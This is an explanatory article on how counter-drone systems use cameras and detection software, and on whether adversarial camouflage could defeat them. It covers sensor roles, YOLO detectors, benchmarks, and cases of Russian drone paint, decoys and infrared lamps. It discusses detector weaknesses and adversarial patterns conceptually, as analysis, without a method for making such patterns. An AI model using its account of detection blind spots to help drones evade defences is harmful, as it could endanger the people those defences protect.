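# Camera-based drone detection and adversarial camouflage on the drone

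## Counter-drone systems and the part cameras play in them

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and sometimes weapons to detect, track, identify and stop drones. Airports, military bases and armies in the field use these systems, and demand has grown quickly. Drone-related disruptions at European airports quadrupled in 2025, according to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026). UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) and UAS (unmanned aircraft system) are technical names for drones. Russia launched about 6,500 long-range drones at Ukraine in March 2026 alone, and more than 1,000 got through, according to Ukrainian air force figures in Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026).

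Many counter-drone systems include cameras and software that detects drones in the images. An adversarial pattern, which is a surface pattern computed to cause errors in this software, can make it miss an object or mislabel it. Adversarial camouflage is such a pattern placed on the object it is meant to hide. Whether it would get a drone past a real defence depends on much more than the pattern, including how much the defence relies on its cameras.

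### From detection to engagement

Militaries describe drone defence as a chain of steps, and several countries have their own version. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) lists seven steps: prevention, detection, tracking, classification and identification, designation of intent, engagement, and forensics afterwards. Detection establishes that something is there. Tracking links successive detections into a track, a series that the system treats as one moving object. Identification determines whether the object is a bird or a drone, and if a drone, which type. A person or an automated system then has to decide whether it is a threat. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns in *UAS Detection, Mitigation, and Response on Airports* that detection systems cannot determine intent. Engagement can mean jamming the drone's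 radio link, feeding it false navigation signals, or physically hitting or catching it.

Counter-drone systems get their information from four kinds of sensor. Radar transmits radio waves and measures the reflections, which show an object's size, speed and movement, according to the US Department of Defense's short guide *Counter-UAS Operations*. Radar works at long range and in the dark, but small drones are hard to detect because they reflect little and tend to fly low, where the ground and buildings add unwanted reflections. Birds reflect about as weakly as small drones, and *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) lists birds as a source of false alarms.

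Radio receivers pick up the signals that pass between a drone and its controller and compare them with a library of known types. With several antennas, they can also locate the drone and sometimes the pilot, whom no other sensor can locate. Microphones pick up the sound of motors and propellers, and are useful where buildings or terrain limit radar and radio. Wind and background noise make them less effective, as *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) notes, although it proposes a microphone-based system.

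Cameras add images to the data a counter-drone system collects. An ordinary camera is cheap and captures detail that a person can examine, but it needs light and clear air. Thermal cameras, which record heat, work at night. Short-wave infrared cameras, which record light just beyond the visible range, work by day and by night, according to *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025). Cameras also transmit nothing, which matters to soldiers who want to hide their position.

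### Three jobs for the camera

Cameras do three quite different things in this chain, and a missed drone costs something different in each.

The most demanding task for a camera is wide-area search, where it has to find a drone with no hint from another sensor. In a view wide enough for this, the drone covers only a few pixels. If the software misses it and no other sensor is present, nobody knows to look for it.

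At least at fixed sites, cameras are much more often used to confirm a detection. Radar or a radio receiver detects an object, the camera turns towards it and zooms in, and an operator or software checks what it is. The Department of Defense guide gives cameras this role. So does an FAA presentation summarised in Unmanned Aerial Online's *Why Radio-Frequency Detection Misses Autonomous Drones, and What Airports Layer on Top* (2026). It describes radar and radio receivers as the primary sensors at airports, with cameras and microphones usually validating what they detect. *HORUS Final Paper*, by Barduson, Carrasco and colleagues, reports that engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center also chose radar as the primary sensor and cameras as the secondary one when they surveyed the equipment they already had. If the camera misses the drone, the operator still knows from the radar track that something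 is there, but without a picture may wait too long to respond or dismiss it as a bird.

The third job is to guide a weapon or an interceptor drone (a drone built to hit or catch other drones) onto the target in the final stage of an attack. The Ukrainian crews in the Reuters report have a few minutes to act once a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, appears on their radar. They steer an interceptor towards the dot on the screen until they see the Shahed through the interceptor's own camera, then fly at it and detonate. Radar gets the interceptor close, but the crew needs the camera to finish the attack. One crew's commander described a night of ten launches in which they did not find a single Shahed, and the same crew had to abandon its mission on a foggy night in March.

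Engineers are now automating this last stretch. In *Project SCOUT*, Yousuf, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a defending drone that finds and follows an incoming drone using only its onboard camera and computer, and moves to block its path. A quadcopter has to tilt to accelerate, and a camera fixed to its body tilts too, so chasing a target can push the target out of view. *ISB-NMPC* (2026) proposes a controller for this problem.

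### Drones that send no radio signal

For years, radio receivers were the convenient way to detect drones, because most drones needed a radio link, which defenders could also jam. Fibre-optic drones remove both advantages by sending video and the pilot's commands through a hair-thin cable, which unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. The only radio emission left is the very weak one from the onboard electronics. In *Fiber Optic Drones*, an article for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, Braszko (2025) concludes that such drones can escape the many counter-drone systems that rely on radio detection to find and follow a target.

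Fibre-optic drones have spread fast. Hezbollah began using them against Israeli forces in southern Lebanon in March 2026, at an estimated $300 to $400 apiece (Stracquadanio, 2026, *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*). Idan's *The next drone threat won't look like the last* puts their share at 30% to 50% in some Ukrainian frontline units, though this is a vendor's claim. Self-guided drones raise the same difficulty, because a drone that follows preset waypoints, or steers by recognising what its own camera shows, needs no link at all. Radio is still the most common way of controlling a drone, according to a July 2026 Pentagon handbook summarised in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*.

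Cameras are not the only sensors that can detect fibre-optic drones, because the cable replaces the radio signal but the airframe still reflects radar waves. UNIAN's *Британцы ищут способы "приземлять" дроны на оптоволокне*, a Russian-language report on a British search for countermeasures, calls drone-detection radar useless against these drones, which is mistaken as a general statement. The same Pentagon handbook, as Siegel relates in the defence outlet Warrior Maven, describes how Ukraine combines microphones, cameras with recognition software, radar and laser ranging to track drones accurately enough to shoot at them.

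Cameras have become more important against drones controlled by cable for two reasons. First, one of the two main long-range sensors can't detect these drones, and the other, radar, transmits a signal that can reveal the position of a unit near the front. Second, jamming doesn't affect these drones, so the defender has to hit or catch them. This requires precise aim at a small, fast object over the last few hundred metres, a task for which cameras are the best sensor.

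### A fixed site and an automated response

*Honeywell unveils new system to counter swarm drones, protect high-value assets* (Rai, 2024) reports that Honeywell's SAMURAI can be mounted on vehicles or installed at fixed sites. The fixed version shows the usual arrangement of sensors. *Honeywell Expands Samurai Counter-Drone Capabilities* (Bailey) describes a demonstration set-up in which four radar panels each cover about 110 degrees, enough for a full circle with some overlap, out to around 20 kilometres. Radio receivers supplement the radar, and visible and infrared cameras or microphones supplement both. Software combines the sensor data and gives each drone a hostility score based on rules the customer has set in advance. Operators can override the score, for instance when they recognise an oil refinery's own drone with a faulty transmitter. The system can run semi-autonomously or fully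 autonomously, but customers typically want a person to approve the use of physical force.

Merging reports is a large part of what Honeywell is selling. A company director told Military Times that operators of some other systems have to watch six, seven or eight separate screens. Honeywell (2025) also reported two successful demonstrations against drone swarms in front of US military operators. The range and the successes are the company's own claims. The system's layout matters more here, because a drone that the camera software missed would presumably still have a radar track and a score.

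ForceField, which the Israeli company Axon Vision launched in July 2026, protects moving troops and vehicles, chiefly against fibre-optic first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly using video from the drone's own camera. According to the company's announcement, in EDR Magazine's *Axon Vision introduces ForceField* (2026), it detects drones passively by day and night without any outside sensor. A 360-degree sensor finds the drones, software ranks them by urgency, and the system then triggers the weapon automatically. A person supervises the process and can step in, an arrangement the industry calls "man-on-the-loop".

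Axon Vision does not specify the type of passive sensor in the announcement. It is probably a thermal camera, because the company's related product EDGE ClearSky uses thermal sensing, according to Security.World's *Axon Vision Completes EDGE ClearSky Drone Evaluation*. The company also says the system detected, tracked and stopped FPV drones in real time during live-fire trials, but it published no hit rate or number of attempts with that claim.

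### Detectors, scores and thresholds

A detector is software that marks objects in a camera image with a box, a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how strongly that part of the image matches the label. Whoever sets up the system chooses a threshold, and the software discards every detection that scores below it. Two measures of a detector's performance are recall, which is the share of the drones present that it finds, and the number of false alarms, which are detections where there is no drone.

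Suppose a test uses 200 images: 100 show one drone each, and 100 show only birds and sky. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector finds 80 of the drones, a recall of 80%, and raises 5 false alarms by labeling birds as drones. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 might raise the number of drones found to 93 and the number of false alarms to 22. Now suppose a pattern on a drone's surface reduces its score from 0.70 to 0.40. The detector would miss that drone at the higher threshold but still report it at the lower one. An airport cannot simply choose the lower threshold and accept the extra false alarms because, as the FAA points out, the response to an alarm can itself disrupt air traffic.

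A confidence score is also not the probability that the detector is right. Golovchits and colleagues stress that a network can give a high score on strong evidence or on hardly any. Using thermal video of drones, they replaced a detector's output stage with one designed to report how much evidence supported each judgement. Tracking did not improve, and the new version drew more boxes on frames without a drone. Among confident detections, its uncertainty measure was, if anything, slightly worse than the ordinary score at identifying errors (0.82 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect).

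A working system rarely acts on one image, so a single miss matters less. The SCOUT drone keeps even very weak detections, with scores as low as 0.06, as candidates for continuing a track. It drops a track only after half a second without a valid detection, which is about 24 images in a row at its average of 48 images a second. In a representative test flight, the system had a valid detection in 92.2% of frames. That is a respectable figure for a small onboard computer, but the team had tuned the detector on several thousand pictures of the same model of drone it had to find, and the defender moved only sideways and up and down.

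In the literature, "UAV detection" often means detecting cars or people from a drone above them. Results from that task do not automatically apply to detecting a drone against the sky.

### The argument in four premises

The case that adversarial camouflage is a serious danger to drone defence needs four things to be true:

1. Important decisions in drone defence depend on the camera.
2. A pattern on the drone can make the detector miss it.
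3. The effect survives on a real drone, against a detector that the pattern's makers have not seen.
4. Better detectors and other sensors do not restore what the defence has lost.

The first premise is true of some defences. It is weakest at airports and other fixed sites, where radar and radio receivers raise the alarm and cameras are used to check it. The research literature can give a different impression, because what researchers publish on differs from what airports install. The survey *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025), for example, describes the mainstream methods as primarily vision-based, or as hybrids that include vision. The FAA's trials do not settle how much cameras contribute. *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) reports 14,772 drone flights at five airports and a 62% completion rate for detection technologies,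 but that rate covers radar, radio receivers and cameras together.

Interceptor drones are a much stronger example of dependence on cameras. A Ukrainian air force commander told Reuters in April 2026 that they bring down 40% of Russia's long-range attack drones, up from around 25% in winter, but the crew in that report could do nothing once its cameras showed only fog. Fortem Technologies sells an interceptor that carries its own radar. Its chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the claim, says in Security.World's *For the first time globally, international police intercepted drones at an airport* that it is better than any manually flown rival. Passive systems for troops on the move may depend on cameras even more heavily, from the first detection to the shot, but for ForceField that conclusion rests on a press release and an inference about the sensor.

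Adversarial patterns mislead software, but the Ukrainian crews find their targets by eye. The failures in fog show that the interceptor needs its camera, but not that it needs a detector, because fog stops a pilot as well as a detector from seeing the target. The argument applies only where software does the detecting, as it already does in SCOUT and apparently in ForceField. Ukraine's defence minister told Reuters that the country is developing automated guidance for its interceptors, partly to cope with bad weather. In October 2026, the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas announced a system of event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures, and said it could turn any drone into an autonomous interceptor. The first premise therefore holds today for a limited but growing group of systems, mostly military and many of them new.

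## How software finds a drone in an image

The second premise is that a pattern on a drone can make a detector miss it. Detectors already miss many unaltered drones, and any effect of a pattern adds to those misses. So it matters how a detector produces its boxes and scores, and how often it fails without a deceptive pattern.

### From pixels to boxes

Drone detection software usually uses YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors that also dominates work with infrared cameras, according to *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026). A YOLO detector first shrinks the frame, commonly until its longer side is 640 pixels. The first part of the network, the backbone, then passes the image through many layers of filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers, often 3 by 3. The software slides it across the image, multiplies each pixel and its neighbours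 by the filter's numbers, and adds up the results. One filter might give large values at vertical edges, another at dark spots. Filters in later layers work on the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of features, such as a dark body with an arm on either side.

A training algorithm learns these filters from thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around the drones. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the filters to bring the network's boxes closer to the human ones. The resulting filters, or learned features, respond to whatever separated drones from background in those images, which may not be anything a person would look for. Lenhard and colleagues trained a detector on thermal videos that had camera text printed over the picture, and it sometimes drew boxes around stray letters.

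The backbone outputs several grids of different resolutions, all coarser than the image. In standard YOLO models, each cell of the finest grid corresponds to 8 by 8 pixels. The middle part of the network, called the neck, combines the grids. The last part, the head, then calculates a candidate box and a confidence score for every cell. An image of 640 by 640 pixels yields 8,400 candidates, nearly all with scores close to zero.

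YOLO does all this in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region. In theory this is slower and more accurate, but Wisniewski, Rana and colleagues (2024) point out in *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data* that in practice the ranking changes from dataset to dataset.

Several neighbouring cells usually produce a box for the same drone, so the software has to remove duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest box that remains. Overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Finally, the software removes boxes that score below the threshold. Many programs apply the threshold first, with the same result. Laroca, dos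 Santos and Menotti (2025) chose a threshold of 0.375 by experiment in *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation*.

### How few pixels a drone covers

Take a camera with a 10-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across. Each pixel covers about 0.9 cm at a distance of 100 m, and the area it covers grows wider in proportion to distance. For a drone 35 cm wide, that gives:

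| Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Drone's width in the full frame | Drone's width after shrinking to 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.9 cm | 38 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 250 m | 2.3 cm | 15 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 500 m | 4.5 cm | 8 pixels | 2.6 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 9.1 cm | 4 pixels | 1.3 pixels |

At 500 m, a drone arm 2 cm thick fills less than half the width of a pixel, so the camera averages it with the sky behind it and the drone appears as a smudge. At that distance, the averaging also removes surface details smaller than a few centimetres before the software receives the image.

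The last column shows the effect of shrinking the frame. Beyond about 160 m, this drone is narrower than a single cell of YOLO's finest grid. If the software used the full frame, that distance would be about 480 m. With a wide lens that covers 90 degrees, the drone is only 3 or 4 pixels wide at 100 m, even in the full frame. This is one reason many fixed sites use radar to find the object and then zoom in with a camera.

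Researchers usually measure detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes, with 100% as a perfect score. A detection normally counts as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least 50%. This rule is strict for tiny targets. If two square boxes 80 pixels wide are misaligned by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, their overlap is 91%. For boxes 8 pixels wide, the same error reduces the overlap to 39%, and the detection counts as wrong.

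Software detects drones much more accurately when it is given more pixels. In *LRDDv3*, Peterson, Mayers and colleagues (2026) trained the same YOLO model twice on images of drones up to 200 m away, some with bounding boxes of only 12 pixels in area. The model's average precision was 54.3% with images shrunk to 640 pixels and 82.2% with 1,920 pixels.

Laroca and colleagues kept the 640-pixel input but ran the detector five times per frame, once on the whole picture and once on each of four overlapping tiles. Average precision over seven videos rose from 55.2% to 73.9%, and in one of them from 1.2% to 44.9%. In another, it fell from 74.1% to 49.9%. That video showed a fairly large white drone in front of a hillside, and in the enlarged tiles distant rocks and bushes looked like small drones, sometimes even to the researchers.

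### From boxes to a track

A detector treats every frame separately, and the simplest trackers link its boxes from frame to frame by extrapolation. If the centre of the box was 100 pixels from the left edge two frames ago and 104 pixels in the last frame, it should now be at about 108, and the software can discard any box too far from that point. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Detector with Frame Dynamics is a Strong Tracker*, added this rule to a system for thermal video. The rule improved the system's tracking score slightly, from 46.3 to 48.1 out of 100 in one test and from 40.5 to 42.8 in another.

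Laroca and colleagues also fill gaps in detection. If the detector finds a drone shortly before and shortly after a frame but not in it, their software draws the missing box between its neighbours and gives it half their average score. This adds a few false alarms. It also requires up to six frames from after the gap, which would cause a delay of about a quarter of a second in live use at 25 frames a second.

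Other trackers store a small picture of the target and look for the best match in each new frame. *UAUTrack* (2025) searches only near the last known position, which takes much less computing than searching the whole frame. Matching appearance works poorly when the target is a blurred speck among similar specks, and worse when the camera is also flying. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this air-to-air case, which an interceptor drone faces. The researchers give their tracker a written description of the target, reasoning that the description stays the same while the target's appearance changes.

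Motion can reveal a target that has no visible shape. If the software subtracts the previous frame from the current one, a still background cancels out and whatever moved remains. *The 3rd Anti-UAV Workshop & Challenge* (2023) reports that competing teams used this method to find targets of a few pixels. Peng and colleagues gave the detector these differences together with the image. For one of their models, average precision rose from 59.6% to 68.9% on one set of videos but only from 81.5% to 81.7% on an easier set. The method loses much of its advantage when the camera moves, because the background no longer cancels out. A bird also shows up in the difference as readily as a drone.

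*Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026) reports cases where detection accuracy improved but tracking performance did not. One likely reason is that average precision does not measure how misses are spread over time. Ten misses in a row may end a track, even though the same number scattered over a minute would hardly disturb it.

### Heat in place of shape

Thermal cameras can also help when a drone is too small in the image for its shape to be visible, because its motors and battery warm up in flight and can stand out against a cold sky. But thermal cameras have fewer pixels than visible-light cameras. Most public thermal datasets have a resolution of 640 by 512, so with a 10-degree lens a 35 cm drone is again only 2.6 pixels wide at 500 m.

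Lenhard and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center measured how well this works. They trained seven YOLO models on CST Anti-UAV, a collection of 220 thermal videos of mostly tiny drones in difficult surroundings, and tested them on videos held out from the same collection. At a threshold of 0.25, their main model missed 53.7% of the drones, but only 3% of its detections were false. The model that missed the fewest drones missed 41.9%, and more than a third of its detections were false.

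The main model missed 12% of drones over water and 22% in the sky sequences, but 64% in front of buildings and 68% in urban scenes. It also missed 71% of the smallest drones, those whose boxes covered less than 64 pixels, the area of one cell in YOLO's finest grid. Thermal crossover, when a drone is about as warm as whatever is behind it, affected more than half the drones in the collection and raised the miss rate from 38% to 65%. Background, size and thermal crossover overlap, so these miss rates don't show how much each factor contributes by itself.

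These figures are poor for a sensor meant for night surveillance, but they come from single frames in a dataset designed to be hard. A tracker would fill in some of the missed detections, and a drone is easier to detect against open sky than against a city. Adding an ordinary camera also helps. *UAUTrack*, which combines visible and thermal images, tracked drones more accurately than systems that used only one.

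### Birds, haze and unfamiliar drones

Birds are the best-known source of false alarms. At a distance they are as small as drones, and they vary widely among themselves, which *Drone Recognition Using Deep Learning Methods* (Tang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) lists among the reasons the task remains hard. Heat doesn't reliably distinguish birds from drones, because their thermal profiles overlap, according to *EGD-YOLO* (2025).

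Adding birds to a detector's training images can improve or worsen its performance. Wisniewski and colleagues added computer-generated birds to reduce errors, but average precision on a test full of real birds fell from 49.7% to 40.3%. Laroca and colleagues got slightly better results with birds than without, possibly because they labelled birds as a separate class, whereas Wisniewski and colleagues left theirs unlabelled as part of the background. Laroca and colleagues also tried a second network that rechecked every detection. It removed many false alarms, but it rejected so many real drones that overall performance dropped. Aircraft can also cause false alarms, and the thermal detectors in the German study consistently mistook them for drones.

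Haze reduces contrast exponentially with distance. The classic definition of visibility is the distance at which a dark object keeps only 2% of its contrast against the horizon, so in mist with a visibility of 1 km, a drone 500 m away keeps about 14%. At night, an ordinary camera may record only the drone's lights, as in some of the videos that Wisniewski and colleagues used for testing.

The most persistent problem is detecting drones in images unlike those the detector trained on, which engineers call out of distribution. The difference can lie in the drone, the scenery or the camera. Peterson and colleagues filmed only the DJI Mini 3, a small consumer quadcopter, so a high score on their images is weak evidence of how well a detector finds other drones. Lenhard and colleagues could compare cameras fairly cleanly because one dataset shows the same flights through two thermal cameras. On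 footage from the sharper camera, a detector trained on that camera's footage reached an average precision of 69.0% under a lenient overlap rule, while one trained on the other camera's footage reached 45.9%. In another sequence, the camera automatically adjusted its contrast and the detector lost a drone that was still plainly visible.

In the worst case, the main model from the CST collection missed 99.9% of the drones in the thermal part of LRDDv3. LRDDv3's thermal images show heat in artificial colours instead of shades of grey, which may explain part of the failure, but the camera was also airborne and the scenes were different.

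### Training on artificial images

Real footage of drones is expensive to film and label, but computer graphics can supply any number of images with perfect labels. In 2024, Wisniewski and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector entirely on computer-generated images and tested it on three collections of real ones. They compared its results with published results for the same type of detector trained on real images from each collection.

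| Real test images | Trained on artificial images | Trained on real images from the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| MAV-Vid | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| Drone-vs-Bird | 49.8% | 63.2% |
| Anti-UAV | 67.8% | 97.7% |

On MAV-Vid, the easiest of the three, artificial images were nearly as good as real ones. The large gap on Anti-UAV is probably due in large part to the crosshairs and Chinese characters that the recording camera printed on the picture, which the artificial images lacked. More images would not have closed the gap, since the results levelled off at around 5,000.

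*SimD3* (2026) introduces a richer set of artificial images, with birds as distractors and drones carrying payloads, and also improves the detector. It still describes getting detectors to work on unfamiliar real images as challenging, and its detectors still fail when the drone covers extremely few pixels.

### The public benchmarks

Researchers compare their systems on shared collections of images and videos, often through competitions. *The 2nd Anti-UAV Workshop & Challenge* (2021) reports that the Anti-UAV series began in 2020 with 160 visible and infrared video sequences and grew to 280 thermal sequences in its second edition. The fourth edition, in 2025, supplied 223 thermal videos for training. It scores a system by the average overlap between the system's box and the true one across all frames, with a penalty for losing a drone that is present.

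The series also gave its name to several separate datasets. One, often called just Anti-UAV, has 318 pairs of visible and thermal videos with 580,000 hand-checked or annotated boxes, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026). The later CST dataset showed how narrow the earlier data had been. *CST Anti-UAV* (2025) reports that 19 of 22 trackers improved by more than 10% when researchers retrained them on CST instead of Anti-UAV410, until then the most varied dataset.

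Drone-vs-Bird focuses on small, distant drones in footage where birds are common. Its eighth edition, also in 2025, provided 77 videos of widely varying quality, with boxes around the drones but not the birds. The organisers do not publish the answers for the test videos, so teams cannot tune their systems to them. Laroca and colleagues finished in the top three, but they could publish scores only for seven training videos that they had chosen and set aside themselves.

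The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *2025 VIP Cup Competition Official Document* requires entrants to do more than draw a box around a drone. They must distinguish drones from birds in paired infrared and visible images, report whether a drone is approaching or receding, and identify its payload.

The highest scores come from still images. *AutoUAVFormer* (2026), a detector designed partly by automated search, scored 98.6% on Det-Fly, a set of about 13,000 air-to-air images, and 95.5% on DUT Anti-UAV, which has 10,000 images of more than 35 drone models.

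| Benchmark | Task | Result from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4th Anti-UAV Challenge | Track a drone in thermal video, starting position known | 73.2 out of 100 (Peng and colleagues, first place) |
| 4th Anti-UAV Challenge | The same, starting position unknown | 66.8 out of 100 (first place) |
| Drone-vs-Bird | Detect drones in visible video | 73.9% average precision on the team's own selection (Laroca and colleagues) |
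| Det-Fly | Detect drones in visible images | 98.6% average precision (*AutoUAVFormer*) |
| DUT Anti-UAV | Detect drones in visible images | 95.5% average precision (*AutoUAVFormer*) |
| LRDDv3, visible part | Detect drones up to 200 m away | 82.2% average precision (Peterson and colleagues) |
| CST Anti-UAV | Detect tiny drones in thermal video | 73.1% average precision (Lenhard and colleagues) |

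The scores in different rows are not comparable, and even on a single benchmark the training data can matter more than the detector. Peterson and colleagues tested four detectors on Det-Fly after training each on a different collection. The best reached 48.5%, about half of *AutoUAVFormer*'s score on the same benchmark. The models and image sizes differ, but most of the gap is probably because developers normally train on part of the benchmark they report. A counter-drone system at a new site, like the detectors in Peterson's test, has to work on images from a source it was not trained on.

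### What the scores leave out

Tracking tests often start with the drone in view and its position given. A real system has to notice the drone first, and find it again after it passes behind a building. In the 2025 challenge, Peng and colleagues scored 73.2 points to win the part that gave the drone's starting position, but scored 57.1 in the part that did not. The two parts used different videos, so the missing position may not account for the whole difference.

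Images of empty sky are largely missing too. The CST collection averages slightly more than one drone per frame, but a camera at an airport may run for weeks without recording a hostile one. At 25 frames a second, the camera produces 90,000 images an hour, so a false box in one of every 10,000 images would mean nine false detections an hour. Average precision on a collection full of drones can't show whether a detector keeps false detections that rare.

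The distances are short as well. Most images in LRDDv3, a collection made for long-range detection, show drones within 50 m of the camera, and no drone is more than 200 m away. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 200 m in about seven seconds.

Most importantly, the published descriptions of these collections list snow, glare, clutter and drones half hidden by trees, but no drone altered to mislead the software. The hard cases are accidental, such as a drone that is as warm as the wall behind it. Benchmark scores therefore measure how often a detector misses an ordinary drone, and any experiment with a camouflaged drone needs that figure for comparison. For example, if the main thermal model in the German study missed 70% of drones carrying an adversarial pattern, that would be a large increase over the 22% of plain drones it missed in the sky sequences, but almost no increase over the 68% it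 missed in urban scenes.

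## Paint, disguise, decoys, glare and adversarial patterns told apart

News reports call almost any change to a military object's appearance "camouflage", from black paint to old tyres laid on a wing. Most of these changes have nothing to do with adversarial patterns, so a photograph of an oddly painted drone is weak evidence for the second premise until we know how the paint would work and against whom.

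### Five ways to defeat recognition

| Method | How it works | Whom or what it affects | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | The target comes close to its background in brightness, colour or heat | People and software alike | The background, the light and the type of camera |
| Resemblance | The target looks like something else | People, and software that sorts objects by type | What the observer expects, and how much detail the image shows |
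| Decoys | Extra objects look like the real target | Whoever decides what to shoot at, whether a person or a program | Low cost, and the difficulty of telling real from false |
| Glare | A bright light swamps the sensor | The sensor itself, or the eye behind it | Whether the sensor records that kind of light, and whether the light points at it |
| Adversarial pattern | A computed surface pattern lowers the confidence score or changes the label | Software, often one detector and its close relatives | How similar the defender's detector is to the one the designers used, and how much of the pattern survives in the image |

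One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a person looking at the same picture would make the detector's mistake. Blending and resemblance often fool people too, because the image lacks the necessary information or contains misleading information. With an adversarial pattern, a person still sees a drone with a strange pattern on it.

The other mark of an adversarial pattern is that someone computed it. In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Lohn, Khan and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial attack" for changes that an attacker calculates from a network's parameters, which include the numbers in its filters. That definition is slightly too narrow, since an attacker can also work from a detector's outputs, but calculation is essential. Designers repeatedly adjust the pattern to make the detector's result worse, much as training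 adjusts the filters to make it better. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle whose shell pattern led software to label it a rifle. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist, describes the case.

Unlike the other four, glare doesn't mislead anyone about what is there. It blinds the camera, so the operator sees a white blot and can tell that something is wrong, whereas nothing on the screen shows that a detector has missed a drone.

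A decoy drone is still a drone, so detecting it is not a false alarm. The mistake comes later, when someone fires an interceptor at it.

### Black paint on the Geran

Russia's Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, had been light grey, but in November 2023 black ones began to arrive. Yuriy Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said in Ukrinform's *Air Force says Russian drones now harder to detect* that the paint would make them harder to see for mobile fire groups, the crews who hunt drones with vehicle-mounted guns. Russian military bloggers also said the black drones were harder to detect against the night sky, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 25, 2023*.

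This is ordinary blending, and it deceives people and software in the same way, by reducing the contrast between the drone and its background. It stops working when the background changes. Ihnat told UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, that Iran had made both light and black Shaheds, presumably to use the light ones by day and the dark ones by night. Paint doesn't hide the engine's heat, so a thermal camera would still record a black Geran.

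Ukrainian defenders shot down 74 of the 75 drones launched on the night of 25 November, according to Espreso's *Russia starts painting drones black to complicate detection*. This suggests that the paint did not help the attackers much, but the evidence is weak. Ihnat did not say how many of the 75 were black or how the defenders found them, and there was no comparison with grey drones on a similar night. He also said that the new drones contained a radar-absorbing material, so even if more had got through, it would have been unclear whether the paint or the material was responsible.

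Russia kept painting its Geran drones anyway. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that one of the two Geran factories painted its drones uniformly from the start, while the other at first painted only part of each one. CSIS takes this as a sign that the change was not yet standard.

Nobody seems to have measured how black paint on a drone affects detection. The closest evidence comes from the German tests of thermal detectors, which missed more of the drones that were about as warm as their background, but those drones blended in by accident.

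### Mock missiles and decoy drones

In late 2025, a Shahed-type drone appeared with an R-60, a short-range air-to-air missile that could threaten the helicopters and aircraft hunting the drone. According to CSIS, other drones were carrying dummy missiles within four months. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported the dummies in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. He thought the Russians wanted to intimidate aircrews and attract the attention of interceptor units.

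A drone with a dummy missile makes no attempt to hide. It is a Shahed that resembles a more dangerous Shahed, and it works only because a few real missiles are in use. The people it deceives are pilots and interceptor crews. It could also deceive software that identifies a drone's payload, a task that the 2025 VIP Cup set its entrants, but no report mentions such software in this role. Beskrestnov expected army aviation to cope. He was more worried that many interceptor units would all go after the same "important" target, and he called for ways to distinguish the fakes. He gave no figures for interceptors diverted or flights called off. (The laws of war permit this kind of bluff but forbid some others, such as posing as a medical aircraft.)

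Decoy drones do the same thing on a much larger scale. Russia builds two main types, the Gerbera and the Parodya, to mimic the Geran and exhaust or distract the defence. Sutea, an open-source analyst, writes in the opinion article *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine* that they cost around $10,000 each and make up roughly 40% of all Russian drone launches. If that share held in March 2026, when Russia launched about 6,500 long-range drones, some 2,600 of them were decoys. A defence that could not tell decoys from Gerans would have used two of every five interceptors on the cheaper decoys.

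Better recognition solves only part of this problem. A growing share of the decoys carry small warheads, so a crew that correctly identifies a Gerbera still can't safely ignore it. Sutea thinks crews can't determine in real time whether a drone is a decoy or a threat. His figures cover how many decoys Russia launches, but not how many interceptors the decoys use up or how many Gerans get through as a result.

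Russia has tried cruder decoys, painting outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

### Infrared lamps

On 2 January 2026, Beskrestnov published a photograph of an infrared lamp on a Shahed-type drone. He had not seen one before, and he wrote that it was meant to dazzle interceptor drones and aircraft. In comments under the post, he suggested that the lamp might instead be a beacon for other camera-equipped drones to follow. Ukrainska Pravda's *Infrared spotlight detected on Russian Shahed drone, likely to evade Ukrainian interceptors* (2026) also reports this second explanation.

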